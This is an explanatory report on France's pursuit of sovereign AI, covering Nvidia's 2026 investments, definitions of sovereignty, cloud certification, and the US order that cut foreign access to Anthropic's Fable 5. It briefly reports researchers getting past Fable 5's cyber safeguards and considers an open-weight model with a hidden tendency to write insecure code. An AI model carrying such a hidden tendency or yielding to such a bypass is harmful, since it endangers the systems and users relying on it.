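# France's own path in AI and Nvidia's part in it

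## Nvidia's October 2026 announcements in Paris and their background

On 13 October 2026 Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the American chip company Nvidia, announced in Paris that Nvidia would invest in four French start-ups: Doctolib, Genesis AI, Pigment and Entalpic. Nvidia designs most of the chips on which large AI models run. Huang also said that Nvidia would announce $2 billion of new European investments within a week, on top of the $8 billion it had invested in Europe over the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia plans $2 billion in new European AI investments*. Paris was the first stop of a tour that continued to London and Berlin, and Huang met President Emmanuel Macron there. Nvidia said they discussed its investments in France, open-source software and AI safety, according to 凤凰网's *黄仁勋又出手了，英伟达拟再砸20亿美元加码欧洲AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg story.

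The next day, the broadcaster Euronews covered the news in *As the US and China race ahead in AI* (2026), with a headline in which France "carves its own path" with Nvidia's help. Whether such a path is a country's own depends on which parts of the technology the country needs to control and how well it could manage if a foreign supplier withdrew the rest.

### Where the $10 billion comes from

Euronews put Nvidia's investment at "almost $10 billion in Europe". This probably combines two figures Huang gave for the whole of Europe, $8 billion for the past year and $2 billion to come. A week later he put Germany's share at nearly $1 billion, as reported in EconoTimes' *Huang Puts Nvidia’s Germany Investment at Nearly $1 Billion* (2026). The Paris reports in Hürriyet Daily News and 凤凰网 contain no such figure for France. The $10 billion is not for France alone, and nobody outside Nvidia can calculate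 the French share.

It is also hard to tell how much of the sum Nvidia has actually spent. On 13 October Huang still separated past investments from deals to come. On 21 October, in Berlin, he said that Nvidia had invested nearly $10 billion in the past year, according to *Nvidia investiert 10 Milliarden in Europa* (2026) in the Austrian magazine trend. Nvidia can hardly have paid out $2 billion in the eight days between the two speeches, so the later figure probably counts announced deals as investments made. Press descriptions of the sum also vary, from a "pledge" in Tech.eu's *Nvidia invests in four German startups* (2026) to a European "strategy" in Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia investit dans Doctolib et trois entreprises françaises de l'IA*. The Chinese business reporter 张, in *英伟达百亿美元投资落子德国，黄仁勋：昔日科技强国掉队，让我十分痛心*, describes a plan that will support universities and research institutes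 as well as companies, which would mean that some of the money will not buy equity.

### The four French companies

Doctolib, in which Nvidia is buying a stake, is by far the best known of the four. It is a mature company, founded in 2013, that handles administrative work for doctors and other medical staff and runs a platform many European patients use to book appointments. It is also the only one for which this report has a recent valuation. In *英伟达黄仁勋欧洲行*, 鲍 reports that existing shareholders sold about €300 million of shares in a secondary sale earlier in 2026. The sale valued Doctolib at about €3.6 billion, down more than a third from €5.8 billion in 2022.

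Pigment sells business planning software with AI features. Entalpic applies AI to chemistry and the search for new materials. Genesis AI works on AI for robots. 鲍 reports that Huang expects "physical AI", especially humanoid robots, to become Nvidia's next very large market.

None of the four companies focuses mainly on general-purpose language models. French work on these models depends mostly on a fifth company, Mistral, in which Nvidia already held a stake.

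Very little is public about the terms. Lecourrier.vn's *Le géant américain Nvidia investit dans Doctolib et trois start-up françaises d’IA* (2026) reports that Nvidia is taking equity stakes in all four companies. Hürriyet Daily News and 鲍 give no amounts, percentages or closing dates. At the €3.6 billion valuation from Doctolib's secondary sale, each percent of the company would cost about €36 million. No comparable figure is available for the other three.

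### London, Berlin and the weeks after

In London on 14 October, Nvidia presented planned investments in five more start-ups: Boltz, Foresight, Hiverge, Prima Mente and Riverlane. The journalist Butcher (2026) looked into their histories in *Jensen’s Paris, London, Berlin tour is hoovering up useful startups... for Nvidia*. Riverlane works on error correction for quantum computers and had collaborated with Nvidia before. Foresight sells software that helps builders finish data centres faster, which suits Nvidia because its sales depend on new data centres. Nvidia introduced Boltz as a London start-up, but Butcher found that every funding database places it in Boston, so the national labels in these announcements deserve some caution.

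In London, Nvidia also promised to donate computing worth $250 million over five years to research groups at University College London, Oxford and Imperial College. The groups will use it to study the safety and security of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The trade publication Tech.eu reported the gift together with the French deals in *Nvidia to invest in four French startups, makes $250M UK compute donation* (2026).

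In Berlin on 19 October, the German ministries for economic affairs and for research signed a declaration of intent with Nvidia to develop AI models for German industry, according to EconoTimes' *German Ministries Sign NVIDIA Declaration to Develop Industrial AI Models* (2026). 张 notes that the parties published no detailed terms. Accounts of the Paris stop mention the meeting with Macron but no comparable document. Nvidia also named four German start-ups, again without giving amounts. Agile Robots builds robots for factories, logistics and health care, Avelios Medical makes hospital management software, Mirelo trains models that generate video and audio, and Reflex Aerospace designs and builds satellites.

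According to trend, Huang told his Berlin audience on 21 October that Nvidia had announced stakes in 14 start-ups within the last week, but the names from the three cities add up to 13. Spread evenly over 14 companies, $2 billion would be about $143 million each, which does not fit the companies on the list. Butcher puts Foresight's total publicly announced funding at around $30.5 million, and Hiverge started with $5 million. Either a few large deals account for most of the $2 billion, or much of it goes to something other than these start-ups.

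Three weeks later, on 12 November, NVIDIA announced that Huang had resigned with immediate effect and that Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, would run the company until the board found a successor. Harvey Jones, the new chair of the board, said he expected operations and customer commitments to continue without interruption. NVIDIA did not mention the start-up investments in the announcement.

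The best evidence on the French deals after that comes from Roxanne Varza of Station F, the Paris start-up campus. Two of the four companies are Station F start-ups and a third is a partner, so she is well placed to hear of trouble, but she does not speak for Nvidia. "To our knowledge, none of that is being pulled off the table," she told Bloomberg in an interview summarised in EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s French investment pledges remain intact, Varza says* (2026). She gave no amounts, payment dates or timetable. A month after the Paris event, the four investments were still pledges. Neither Nvidia nor any of the 13 companies appears to have announced a completed deal by early December.

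### Chips, models and megawatts

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers called parameters. Large language models have billions of them, and the biggest have hundreds of billions or more. To produce an answer, the computer turns the request into numbers, multiplies these by the parameters, adds up the products and passes the sums to the model's next layer, where the process largely repeats. The sums within a layer hardly depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU), can work on them at the same time. Engineers first developed GPUs to calculate images for computer games, which requires the same sort of arithmetic.

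Training is the process that sets the parameters. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training program measures the error and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it, then moves on to more text, for trillions of tokens. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. A common rule of thumb gives the amount of arithmetic for each:

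- training: about 6 × N × D operations
- inference: about 2 × N operations per token

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models N includes only the active parameters.

Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If one GPU performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 4,000 GPUs need 1.5 million seconds, or a little over 17 days. Real projects take longer because developers run many experiments first and hardware fails. Generating a 1,000-token answer with the same model takes 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, or a fifth of a second of one GPU's arithmetic. But a popular service gives millions of such answers a day, so over a model's lifetime inference can use more computing than training.

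The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines, under a licence that may restrict some uses. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters on computers it controls or authorises, and customers use the model over the internet. Journalists often call open-weight models "open source", as Hürriyet Daily News does with Mistral's. In stricter usage, an open-source model also comes with its training code and detailed information about its training data, which many developers of open-weight models do not release.

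Companies and governments usually state computing capacity in units of electrical power, because chips differ too much between generations for a count to mean much, and because a grid connection is often harder to get than the chips. A current Nvidia GPU, with its share of the processors, networking and cooling around it, draws very roughly 1.5 to 2 kilowatts. One megawatt (MW) therefore supports some 500 to 700 GPUs, and one gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW, supports half a million or more. The 4,000 GPUs in the example would need 6 to 8 MW. Announcements often quote the power a site will draw when complete, which can be many times what it draws today, and completion can be years away.

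### Nvidia and Mistral

Huang co-founded Nvidia in California in 1993 and led it for 33 years. The company sells its GPUs mostly as parts of complete systems such as Grace Blackwell, which combines a general-purpose processor, Grace, with GPUs of the Blackwell generation. It also supplies CUDA, the software platform programmers use to write code for its chips, and publishes a family of open models called Nemotron. Investing has also become a large part of its business. Hürriyet Daily News reports that Huang has pledged hundreds of billions of dollars around the world to spread the use of AI and of Nvidia's products. In Europe, the company took part in 14 funding rounds in 2025, twice as many as the year before, according to Butcher.

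Many French companies were Nvidia customers well before the October visit. *From Earth to Orbit, France’s Ecosystem Delivers Agentic Computing at Scale* (Ives, 2026), a post on Nvidia's blog from the eve of the Paris event, lists several. The cosmetics group L'Oréal is adding Nvidia software to its research so that chemists can test formulations on a computer before trying them in the laboratory. Mirakl, which makes software for online marketplaces, has processed more than 70 million product listings with open models on Nvidia GPUs. The post is marketing, so its performance figures warrant some skepticism, but it shows how widely Nvidia's products have spread in French business.

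Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral AI in Paris in 2023. It trains general-purpose language models, releases many as open weights and sells services built on them. It also runs its own data centres with Nvidia chips. Mistral trained its newest model on 4,000 Grace Blackwell chips, according to 凤凰网. Ives writes that the company introduced Mistral Large 4 in early October as a private preview, which lets selected users try a model before its general release.

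The two companies made their most prominent joint announcement in June 2025 at VivaTech, the Paris technology fair, where Huang presented a multi-billion-dollar partnership with Mistral and promised to raise Europe's AI computing capacity tenfold within two years. Macron called the partnership a "historic" opportunity for France and Europe, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia marks Paris tech fair with Europe AI push* (2025). In a press release that day, NVIDIA (2025) listed France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom among the countries building AI infrastructure at home and promised that its Blackwell systems would strengthen Europe's "digital sovereignty". Nvidia was already marketing its chips to Europe as a means to independence well over a year before the Euronews headline.

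### The United States, China and France in late 2026

The most capable models on general release in late 2026 are closed models from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, which are some months behind the American leaders. France is a smaller competitor. Its one well-known developer of large general-purpose models, Mistral, competes mainly on open weights, where its strongest rivals are Chinese. The French state has backed computing capacity, and NVIDIA says the national strategy includes more than €109 billion of investment in AI infrastructure. In Paris, Huang urged Europe to "get in the race" and recommended open models as a way to narrow the gap with the United States. He argued that they cost less to use and, according to 鲍, added that users can adapt them to their own languages and sovereignty needs.

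## What "sovereign AI" means

Huang, French ministers, the European Commission and Mistral all speak of sovereignty, but they disagree about who should control what. In *Maîtriser le numérique pour rester souverains*, even the head of the French economy ministry's enterprise directorate calls digital sovereignty a vague concept without shared criteria (Courbe, 2026).

### Four definitions

The French government has stated its aims for sovereign AI more clearly than it has defined the term. In January 2026 Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI and digital affairs, told deputies that France wanted to master its "digital destiny". According to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de Mme Anne Le Hénanff* (2026), she had four priorities: control of networks, data centres, computing and cloud infrastructure; world-class European suppliers; a secure and regulated digital space; and citizens' trust.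 By mastery she meant choosing, qualifying, securing and steering what the country uses, not producing everything alone. She was stricter about the state's own purchases, for which she wanted immunity from non-European law.

The French government's tone hardened in June 2026, after the US government restricted Anthropic's most advanced models to American nationals. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said France should not depend on the goodwill of partners who could cut off access to critical AI at any moment, as Maddyness reported. He also said that France "must have its own tools" and announced €655 million for AI, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France to Invest €655 Mln in AI*. Economy minister Roland Lescure went further, telling deputies that France must depend only on itself for defence and similar uses. Xavier Albertini, the deputy who had questioned him, wanted the country to master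 the whole chain of talent, electricity, computers, chips and models, as the Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne* records. Taken literally, Lescure's position rules out the American chips that Le Hénanff's allows, although his example was software. The domestic intelligence agency was replacing the American company Palantir with the French company ChapsVision.

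Officials are still turning these aims into criteria. Since a Franco-German summit in November 2025, a working group has been drafting simple tests for what counts as a European digital service. Courbe mentions the location of the head office, data, staff and research as possible tests. His Direction générale des Entreprises has invited suppliers of "sovereign" AI for smaller companies to come forward, and its only requirement on origin is a "significant degree" of European anchoring. In January 2026 the government opened an observatory to measure how far France depends on foreign digital technology, starting with a questionnaire to public bodies and companies, according to the Haut-commissariat à la Stratégie et au Plan's *Lancement de l’Observatoire de la souveraineté numérique* (2026).

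The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) defines technological sovereignty as Europe's ability to "develop, control and scale" critical technologies while diversifying its supplies and resisting foreign interference. This requires home-grown capacity at each step of the supply chain, secure supplies from several sources, control over critical data, and a lead in setting standards. The Commission rules out isolation and protectionism. It also admits that the EU makes only around 10% of the world's semiconductors and relies too heavily on the United States and East Asia, including for AI chips. Combining a full European technology stack with open trade gives governments a direction, but it is hard to see which products this definition would exclude.

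The Commission has more precise tests for buying cloud services. Under the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025), officials score providers on eight objectives. The European Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026) puts the number of scoring criteria at 48. Supply chain has the largest weight, 20%, while law and jurisdiction have 10% because the procurement rules already contain legal safeguards. Officials also assign each provider a level for each objective, from SEAL-0 (exclusive control from outside the EU) to SEAL-4 (complete EU control and no critical dependency elsewhere), and reject bids that miss the required minimum on any objective. The Commission used the framework to award a €180 million contract to four providers in April 2026.

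The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, proposed in June 2026, would add a second set of tests, though the European Parliament and the Council can amend it before it becomes law. Public bodies would assess their risks and then buy cloud services at one of four assurance levels. Electron Libre's *72 mentions of “sovereignty,” zero definitions* criticises the Commission for using "sovereign" or "sovereignty" 72 times in 129 pages without defining either. Deloitte's *Responding to the new EU Tech Sovereignty Package* also finds no single definition. The complaint is fair but matters little, since auditors would work from several pages of criteria on ownership, staff, data and software. The Commission left hardware out of those criteria altogether, which is the bigger gap.

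Nvidia's 2025 post on France's AI strategy does not explicitly define "sovereign AI", but its examples suggest what the company means. They include data centres on French soil, low-carbon French electricity and local cloud providers that comply with EU data protection law, with Nvidia's chips throughout. In the same post, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, describes the partnership with Nvidia as a way to combine "strategic autonomy" with Nvidia's technology. In this usage, which suits Nvidia's commercial interests, a country gains sovereignty by building AI infrastructure at home, and relying on Nvidia's chips does not reduce it.

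Mistral gave its own definition in September 2026, when it raised €3 billion. In Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, the company lists four things to control:

- data that stay inside the organisation's boundaries
- models that the organisation can control and customise
- computing that is private and predictable
- systems in production that the organisation can fully control and audit

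The organisation here is Mistral's customer, which may be a government but is more often a company. A bank in Singapore could meet all four conditions without France gaining control of anything. Mistral also promises that customers will never be locked into one vendor's roadmap, pricing or availability. That promise concerns the customer's suppliers and does not cover Mistral's own reliance on Nvidia.

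### Why a server in Paris can fall under American law

Some buyers take sovereignty to mean that their data stay in Europe. The standard reason this is not enough is the US CLOUD Act of 2018. Under the act, a provider subject to US jurisdiction must hand over data in its possession, custody or control when American investigators serve it with a valid warrant or order, wherever the data are stored.

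Suppose a French engineering firm keeps its files in the Paris data centre of an American cloud company. A US prosecutor serves a warrant on the parent company, whose staff copy the files over the network. The company can contest the warrant. EU data protection law restricts such transfers, so the company may have to break one law to obey the other. ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, counts foreign laws of this kind among the threats to cloud users. These laws concern access to data; to cut off a service, the US government would use other powers, such as export controls or sanctions.

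Encryption helps less with AI than with storage. If only the customer holds the keys to stored files, the cloud company can hand over only scrambled data. But an AI model normally has to process a request in readable form. Some recent chips can shield data from the cloud operator even during the computation, but then the customer has to trust the chip's designer instead.

SecNumCloud, a certification from ANSSI, is France's response. The agency added rules against foreign legal access in version 3.2, which it published as ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d’informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022). To qualify, a cloud provider must:

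- store and process customers' data in the EU
- have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in an EU country
- limit each non-EU shareholder to 24% of capital and votes, and all of them together to 39%
- ensure that suppliers under non-EU control have no technical means of obtaining the data
- use only suppliers that leave it able to keep the service running, with its own skills or with help from at least two other companies, unless the supplier is itself certified

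French administrations must use certified services for data they class as sensitive, ANSSI explains.

The certificate does not require European technology. S3NS, a company in the French group Thales, runs cloud services on Google's software and qualified on 17 December 2025, according to Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*. S3NS can inspect the source code and decides who has access to the data, so American investigators cannot easily obtain it. But S3NS relies on Google to develop the software. Without Google, keeping the service running for a while would be much easier than maintaining and improving the code for years.

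French-owned providers have to earn the certificate too. In *SecNumCloud qualification*, Scaleway, a French cloud provider that relies heavily on open-source technology, said it was still working towards it. A European company can also come under US jurisdiction through its business in America. To address this, the Commission's proposed act would require providers at assurance level 2 and above to keep any subsidiary outside the EU legally, technically and organisationally separate.

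### Who controls each layer

An AI service depends on many suppliers, and a country may control only some of them. It helps to divide the service into layers and ask the same four questions about each. Albertini's list also included talent, which every layer needs.

| Layer | Who can stop the service? | Who can read the data? | Who can change the system? | How long would replacement take? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
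| Electricity | Grid operator or power producer | Nobody | Nobody | Years for a large new grid connection |
| Chips | Designer and its government, at least for new deliveries and support | Normally nobody | Designer, through updates | Uncertain |
| Data centre | Owner or local authorities | Operator, if it has access to the machines | Owner | Months to rent, years to build |
| Cloud service | Provider and its government | Provider, unless technical barriers prevent it | Provider | Months to more than a year |
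| Closed model | Developer and its government | Whoever runs the model | Developer | Days to months |
| Open-weight model | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model | Days to months |
| Application | Vendor, if it hosts or licenses the software | Vendor, if it hosts the software | Vendor | Weeks to years |
| Capital | Investors, slowly, by refusing more money | Normally nobody | Shareholders, through the board | Months for a new funding round |

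The replacement times are rough, but cloud services at least have an official reference point. Eubelius notes that under the proposed EU act, a public body that has to change provider would have 12 months to do so, if this is technically feasible and does not interrupt the service.

Capital is the easiest layer to overlook. Samsung Electronics led Mistral's September funding round, together with a European fund managed by EQT and the investment firm PSG Equity. Other participants included Nvidia, BlackRock, a16z, the French public bank Bpifrance and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. In a written question to the government published by the Assemblée nationale, one deputy objects that Mistral's main investors are non-European. Mistral's announcement does not list shareholdings, so readers cannot tell from it whether the company would meet SecNumCloud's ownership limits. The same deputy points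 out that the government had promised a single "sovereign" assistant for all public servants by the end of 2026 without disclosing where it would run. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell who could stop the assistant or read what public servants type into it.

### Four cases

An American provider can shut down its cloud region in Paris (a group of data centres serving nearby customers), by its own choice or on Washington's orders, even though the buildings and electricity are local. It can also read any data customers have not shielded. If the model is American and closed, its developer also decides when to change or retire it. A ministry with many connected systems might need a year or more to leave the provider. Amazon has tried to address such concerns with a separate "European Sovereign Cloud". In a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the French government said that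 this service would need to meet the SecNumCloud 3.2 criteria like any other. A subsidiary wholly owned by Amazon would fail on ownership alone, however well the company separated its operations.

When a customer runs a French open-weight model on an American cloud, the cloud provider can still stop the service and read the requests. The main gain is that the customer can leave more easily, because it can take the same parameters to another provider and replace only the cloud layer. The customer can also fine-tune the model by training it further on its own data. Most of these advantages disappear if the French model is closed and the customer rents it through the American cloud.

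A Chinese open-weight model on a French server raises different worries. Its parameters are numbers in a file, which cannot send anything to China by themselves, and the developer cannot remotely withdraw a copy that the French operator has downloaded. The operator controls the data, can modify the model, and could install another open-weight model within days, though testing might take weeks. But it depends on the developer for the next version, and it cannot fully check what the training has put into this one. A political slant is fairly easy to test for, but a hidden tendency to write insecure code in rare situations would be much harder to find, and it would do more damage if the model worked as an agent with access to other systems.

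When a French model runs in a French-run data centre, control is mostly French. The operator or a French court can stop the service, only the operator can read the data, and the developer and its customers can change the model. The exception is the chips, which almost certainly come from Nvidia. Nvidia does not see the data in normal operation. It is harder to say whether Nvidia or the US government could stop the service, and how soon, and this is equally true of the French server with the Chinese model.

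### Different definitions, different verdicts

No official body has ruled on exactly these four cases, so the table gives the most natural reading of each definition. It assumes that the American cloud stores its data in Europe and that French companies own and run the French sites.

| Definition or test | American cloud region in Paris | French model on an American cloud | Chinese open-weight model on a French server | French model in a French-run data centre |
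|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data stored in Europe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SecNumCloud | No | No | Possible | Possible |
| Proposed EU act | Level 1, perhaps 2 | Level 1, perhaps 2 | Up to level 4 | Up to level 4 |
| Commission's 2025 framework | Low | Low, with some credit for the model | Mixed, with deductions for model and chips | High, with deductions for chips |
| Lecornu's aim that no partner can cut off access | No | No, but the model can move | Yes, if the chips are no obstacle | Yes, if the chips are no obstacle |
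| Nvidia's usage | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral's four kinds of control | Mostly no | Partly | Yes | Yes |

The definitions differ most over the Chinese model. As Deloitte reads the proposed act, the assurance levels cover how a provider delivers an AI system, but not the system itself or its underlying model. A European cloud provider could therefore offer a Chinese model at level 4, while an American provider could not offer even a French one. Level 4 is effectively closed to US-controlled companies, and the Commission expects it to suit about 1% of workloads, according to Mondaq. The Commission could, however, open level 3 to providers from a country that, among other conditions, cannot force them to disrupt their service.

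The European Commission's 2025 framework gives providers credit for models trained under EU control, so a provider would lose points for using a Chinese model. Such a model would also do badly if France made the location of research a criterion. It does well under Mistral's definition, however, because the customer controls everything the definition lists, and Mistral now hosts a Chinese model.

The Commission's two sets of tests also treat the French model in the French-run data centre differently. Under the proposed act, the service could reach level 4 on American chips because the criteria do not cover hardware. Under the 2025 framework, officials consider where the hardware is made and how independent Europe is in processors and accelerators, including GPUs. If the service lost half its marks for supply chain (10 points) and half for technology (7.5 points) because of the chips, but earned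 full marks elsewhere, it would still score 82.5 out of 100. Yet it could not reach SEAL-4 for its supply chain if officials judged the chips to be a critical dependency. That judgement depends on what Nvidia or Washington could withhold from a data centre that is already running, and on how long the operator could manage without it.

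## The risk of losing access to American AI

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two most advanced models, and French customers could not use them for almost three weeks. The episode is the best evidence that French supporters of home-grown AI have, but it supports some parts of their case much more strongly than others.

### From release to reversal

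On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Anthropic gave Fable 5 strong safeguards, especially against misuse in cyberattacks, and offered it to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

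On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm in Washington and 11:21 pm in Paris, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models, including the less powerful Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

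Lutnick did not explain his reasons in the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's case as described by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable 5's safeguards and reach dangerous cyber capabilities, and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

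Anthropic objected the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the bypass as narrow and said the software flaws it exposed were minor, already known, and could be found by other public models. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law. It also warned that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic later reported that, in its tests, several less capable models had found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

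The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had, though customers had none. An official said the administration had already tried and failed to get the company to pause the release, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). *The United States cuts off access to Anthropic's Fable 5* (Nachez, 2026) cites a source who said Anthropic had only 90 minutes to respond.

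On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster reports of misuse and computing power for joint research.

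### A new use of export law

Press accounts of the legal basis differ. According to it-daily's *After Claude Fable 5 Ban*, Washington relied on export category 4E091, which the Biden administration created for model weights in January 2025. In the letter itself, Lutnick instead cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule against supplying the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. He applied them to every foreigner, which the law firm Mayer Brown considers unprecedented. Its *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the instrument as an "is-informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department can tell a single company that it now needs a licence.

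The law probably does not extend that far. A user of Fable 5 sends a question and receives an answer, but never receives the model's parameters. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked the power to control it.

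The department's best reply may be that access to a model would leak the technology itself through distillation, in which a rival asks the model huge numbers of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the export rules do not treat merely potential access to a technology as its release.

An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which left little time for a ruling. Four members of Congress from both parties had also asked him whether the department had skipped a required public notice, according to *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office. Unless a court or Congress settles the matter, French users cannot rule out another such letter from Washington.

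### Why a hosted model can stop overnight

When a French company uses a hosted model, its software sends a request over the internet to servers run by the developer or a cloud partner. The request contains the model's name and a key that identifies the customer, and the servers check both before they pass the text to the model. To withdraw the model, the provider only has to make the servers reject every request for it. This can take minutes and works wherever the customer is. Nachez reports that Amazon's cloud division revoked access in all its regions.

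Moving the servers to France would not protect access, because the American provider would still control the check. The move might still give France some leverage in negotiations, according to *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council's note on the episode.

Blocking only foreigners is harder than blocking everyone. An American company may have French and Indian employees on the same account, and many requests come from software rather than people. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, mentions internal tools, customer systems and automated agents. Some software switches to the newest model automatically, so a company could depend on Fable 5 without choosing it.

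A downloaded open-weight model runs without the developer's servers, so the developer cannot switch it off. A government can forbid the developer to publish the next version and punish companies within its reach for using the current one, but it cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, also considers published weights practically impossible to contain.

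### How Europe reacted

French politicians from the centre to the far right drew similar lessons within a day. Bruno Retailleau, a conservative candidate in the 2027 presidential election, said that a nation dependent on others' technology could be "unplugged overnight". Former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity, and Jordan Bardella of the National Rally called for more support for Mistral. *'Wake-up call'* (Rennolds, 2026) reports these statements and one from Europe minister Benjamin Haddad, who said Europe could not remain an open market for technologies that others design, fund and control.

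In parliament, the deputy Paul Midy asked what the French would say if their nuclear deterrent depended on a decision by Trump. Economy minister Roland Lescure found the comparison apt and said that losing access to a model like Fable 5 would compromise France's development and prosperity, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Accès à Fable 5*. In another answer published by the Assemblée nationale, he expected the order to backfire on the Americans, whose own companies had lost the model, and to need adjusting within days; the first adjustment came ten days later.

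On 16 June the government announced the €655 million for AI, the single assistant for public servants and the domestic intelligence agency's switch from Palantir to ChapsVision. The announcements came four days after Anthropic's shutdown, which suggests a reaction, but that is hardly enough time to plan such a programme, and ministers already had the VivaTech fair that week as an occasion for announcements. French intelligence chiefs had for years described Palantir as a temporary solution, and ChapsVision had held a contract with the agency since 2024. But the agency had renewed Palantir's contract for three years only the previous December (Molle, 2026, *DGSI drops Palantir for French firm, says Sébastien Lecornu*). The shutdown probably hastened the break with Palantir without being its main cause.

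President Macron, who was hosting the G7 summit in Évian that week, called the order "strictly nationalist" and presented more money for French AI as insurance in case cooperation failed (Newsday, 2026). Stargardter reports in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that Macron also argued nobody would buy American AI if Washington might switch it off at any moment. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give allied countries or companies access to advanced American models. Lutnick used the same phrase on 26 June, but the partners he cleared were American.

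The European Commission was more restrained. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners and that the episode again showed why Europe needed technological sovereignty, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received access to Mythos only at the start of June and then lost it. PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* reports that Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen raised the matter with both the Trump administration and Anthropic. The Commission had published its main sovereignty proposals earlier that month, before the shutdown.

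More companies seem to have expressed alarm than changed supplier. Birchall (2026), in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*, quotes Marc Warner, chief technology officer of the consulting company Accenture, as saying that almost nobody had taken the possibility of a cut-off seriously. Arno Schäfer, who runs the Finnish cloud company UpCloud and stands to gain from such worries, said that customers now treated sovereignty as a question of business continuity. In a survey by another cloud company, CUDO Compute, 43% of organisations put cost and performance ahead of sovereignty when deciding where to run AI. Warner thought most executives he spoke to still did so after the shutdown.

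### The argument for a domestic model

These politicians did not spell out a complete argument, but most of what they said fits into four premises:

1. The US government can withdraw access suddenly.
2. Losing access would be costly.
3. A domestic or downloaded model would prevent the loss.
4. Prevention is worth the price.

Washington showed in June that it can withdraw access, but how often it would do so is harder to judge. The French AI and Digital Council gives two earlier examples involving ordinary software. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost access to American digital services after Washington placed him under sanctions. The council still thinks a large or lasting cut-off of office software or cloud hosting is unlikely.

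Macron's commercial point is a good reason to expect restraint. The June order also hurt American customers, and members of Congress were demanding explanations within a week. But Americans lost access to the models only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. If American developers learn to verify nationality, a future order could exclude foreigners alone. Such an order would cause less trouble in Washington and might last much longer than 19 days. The partial reopening on 26 June worked somewhat like this, as approved American organisations regained access while French ones waited.

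The US government can also delay access instead of withdrawing it. On the day of that reopening, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. A delay disrupts French companies less than a withdrawal because what they have already built keeps working, but competitors on the list can use the new model first.

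### What the loss would cost

The damage in June was probably small for most French users. Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days, too short for many companies to build important operations on it. Users could return to Opus 4.8 or switch to another developer's model. A company whose software called Fable 5 by name only had to change a setting and repeat its tests.

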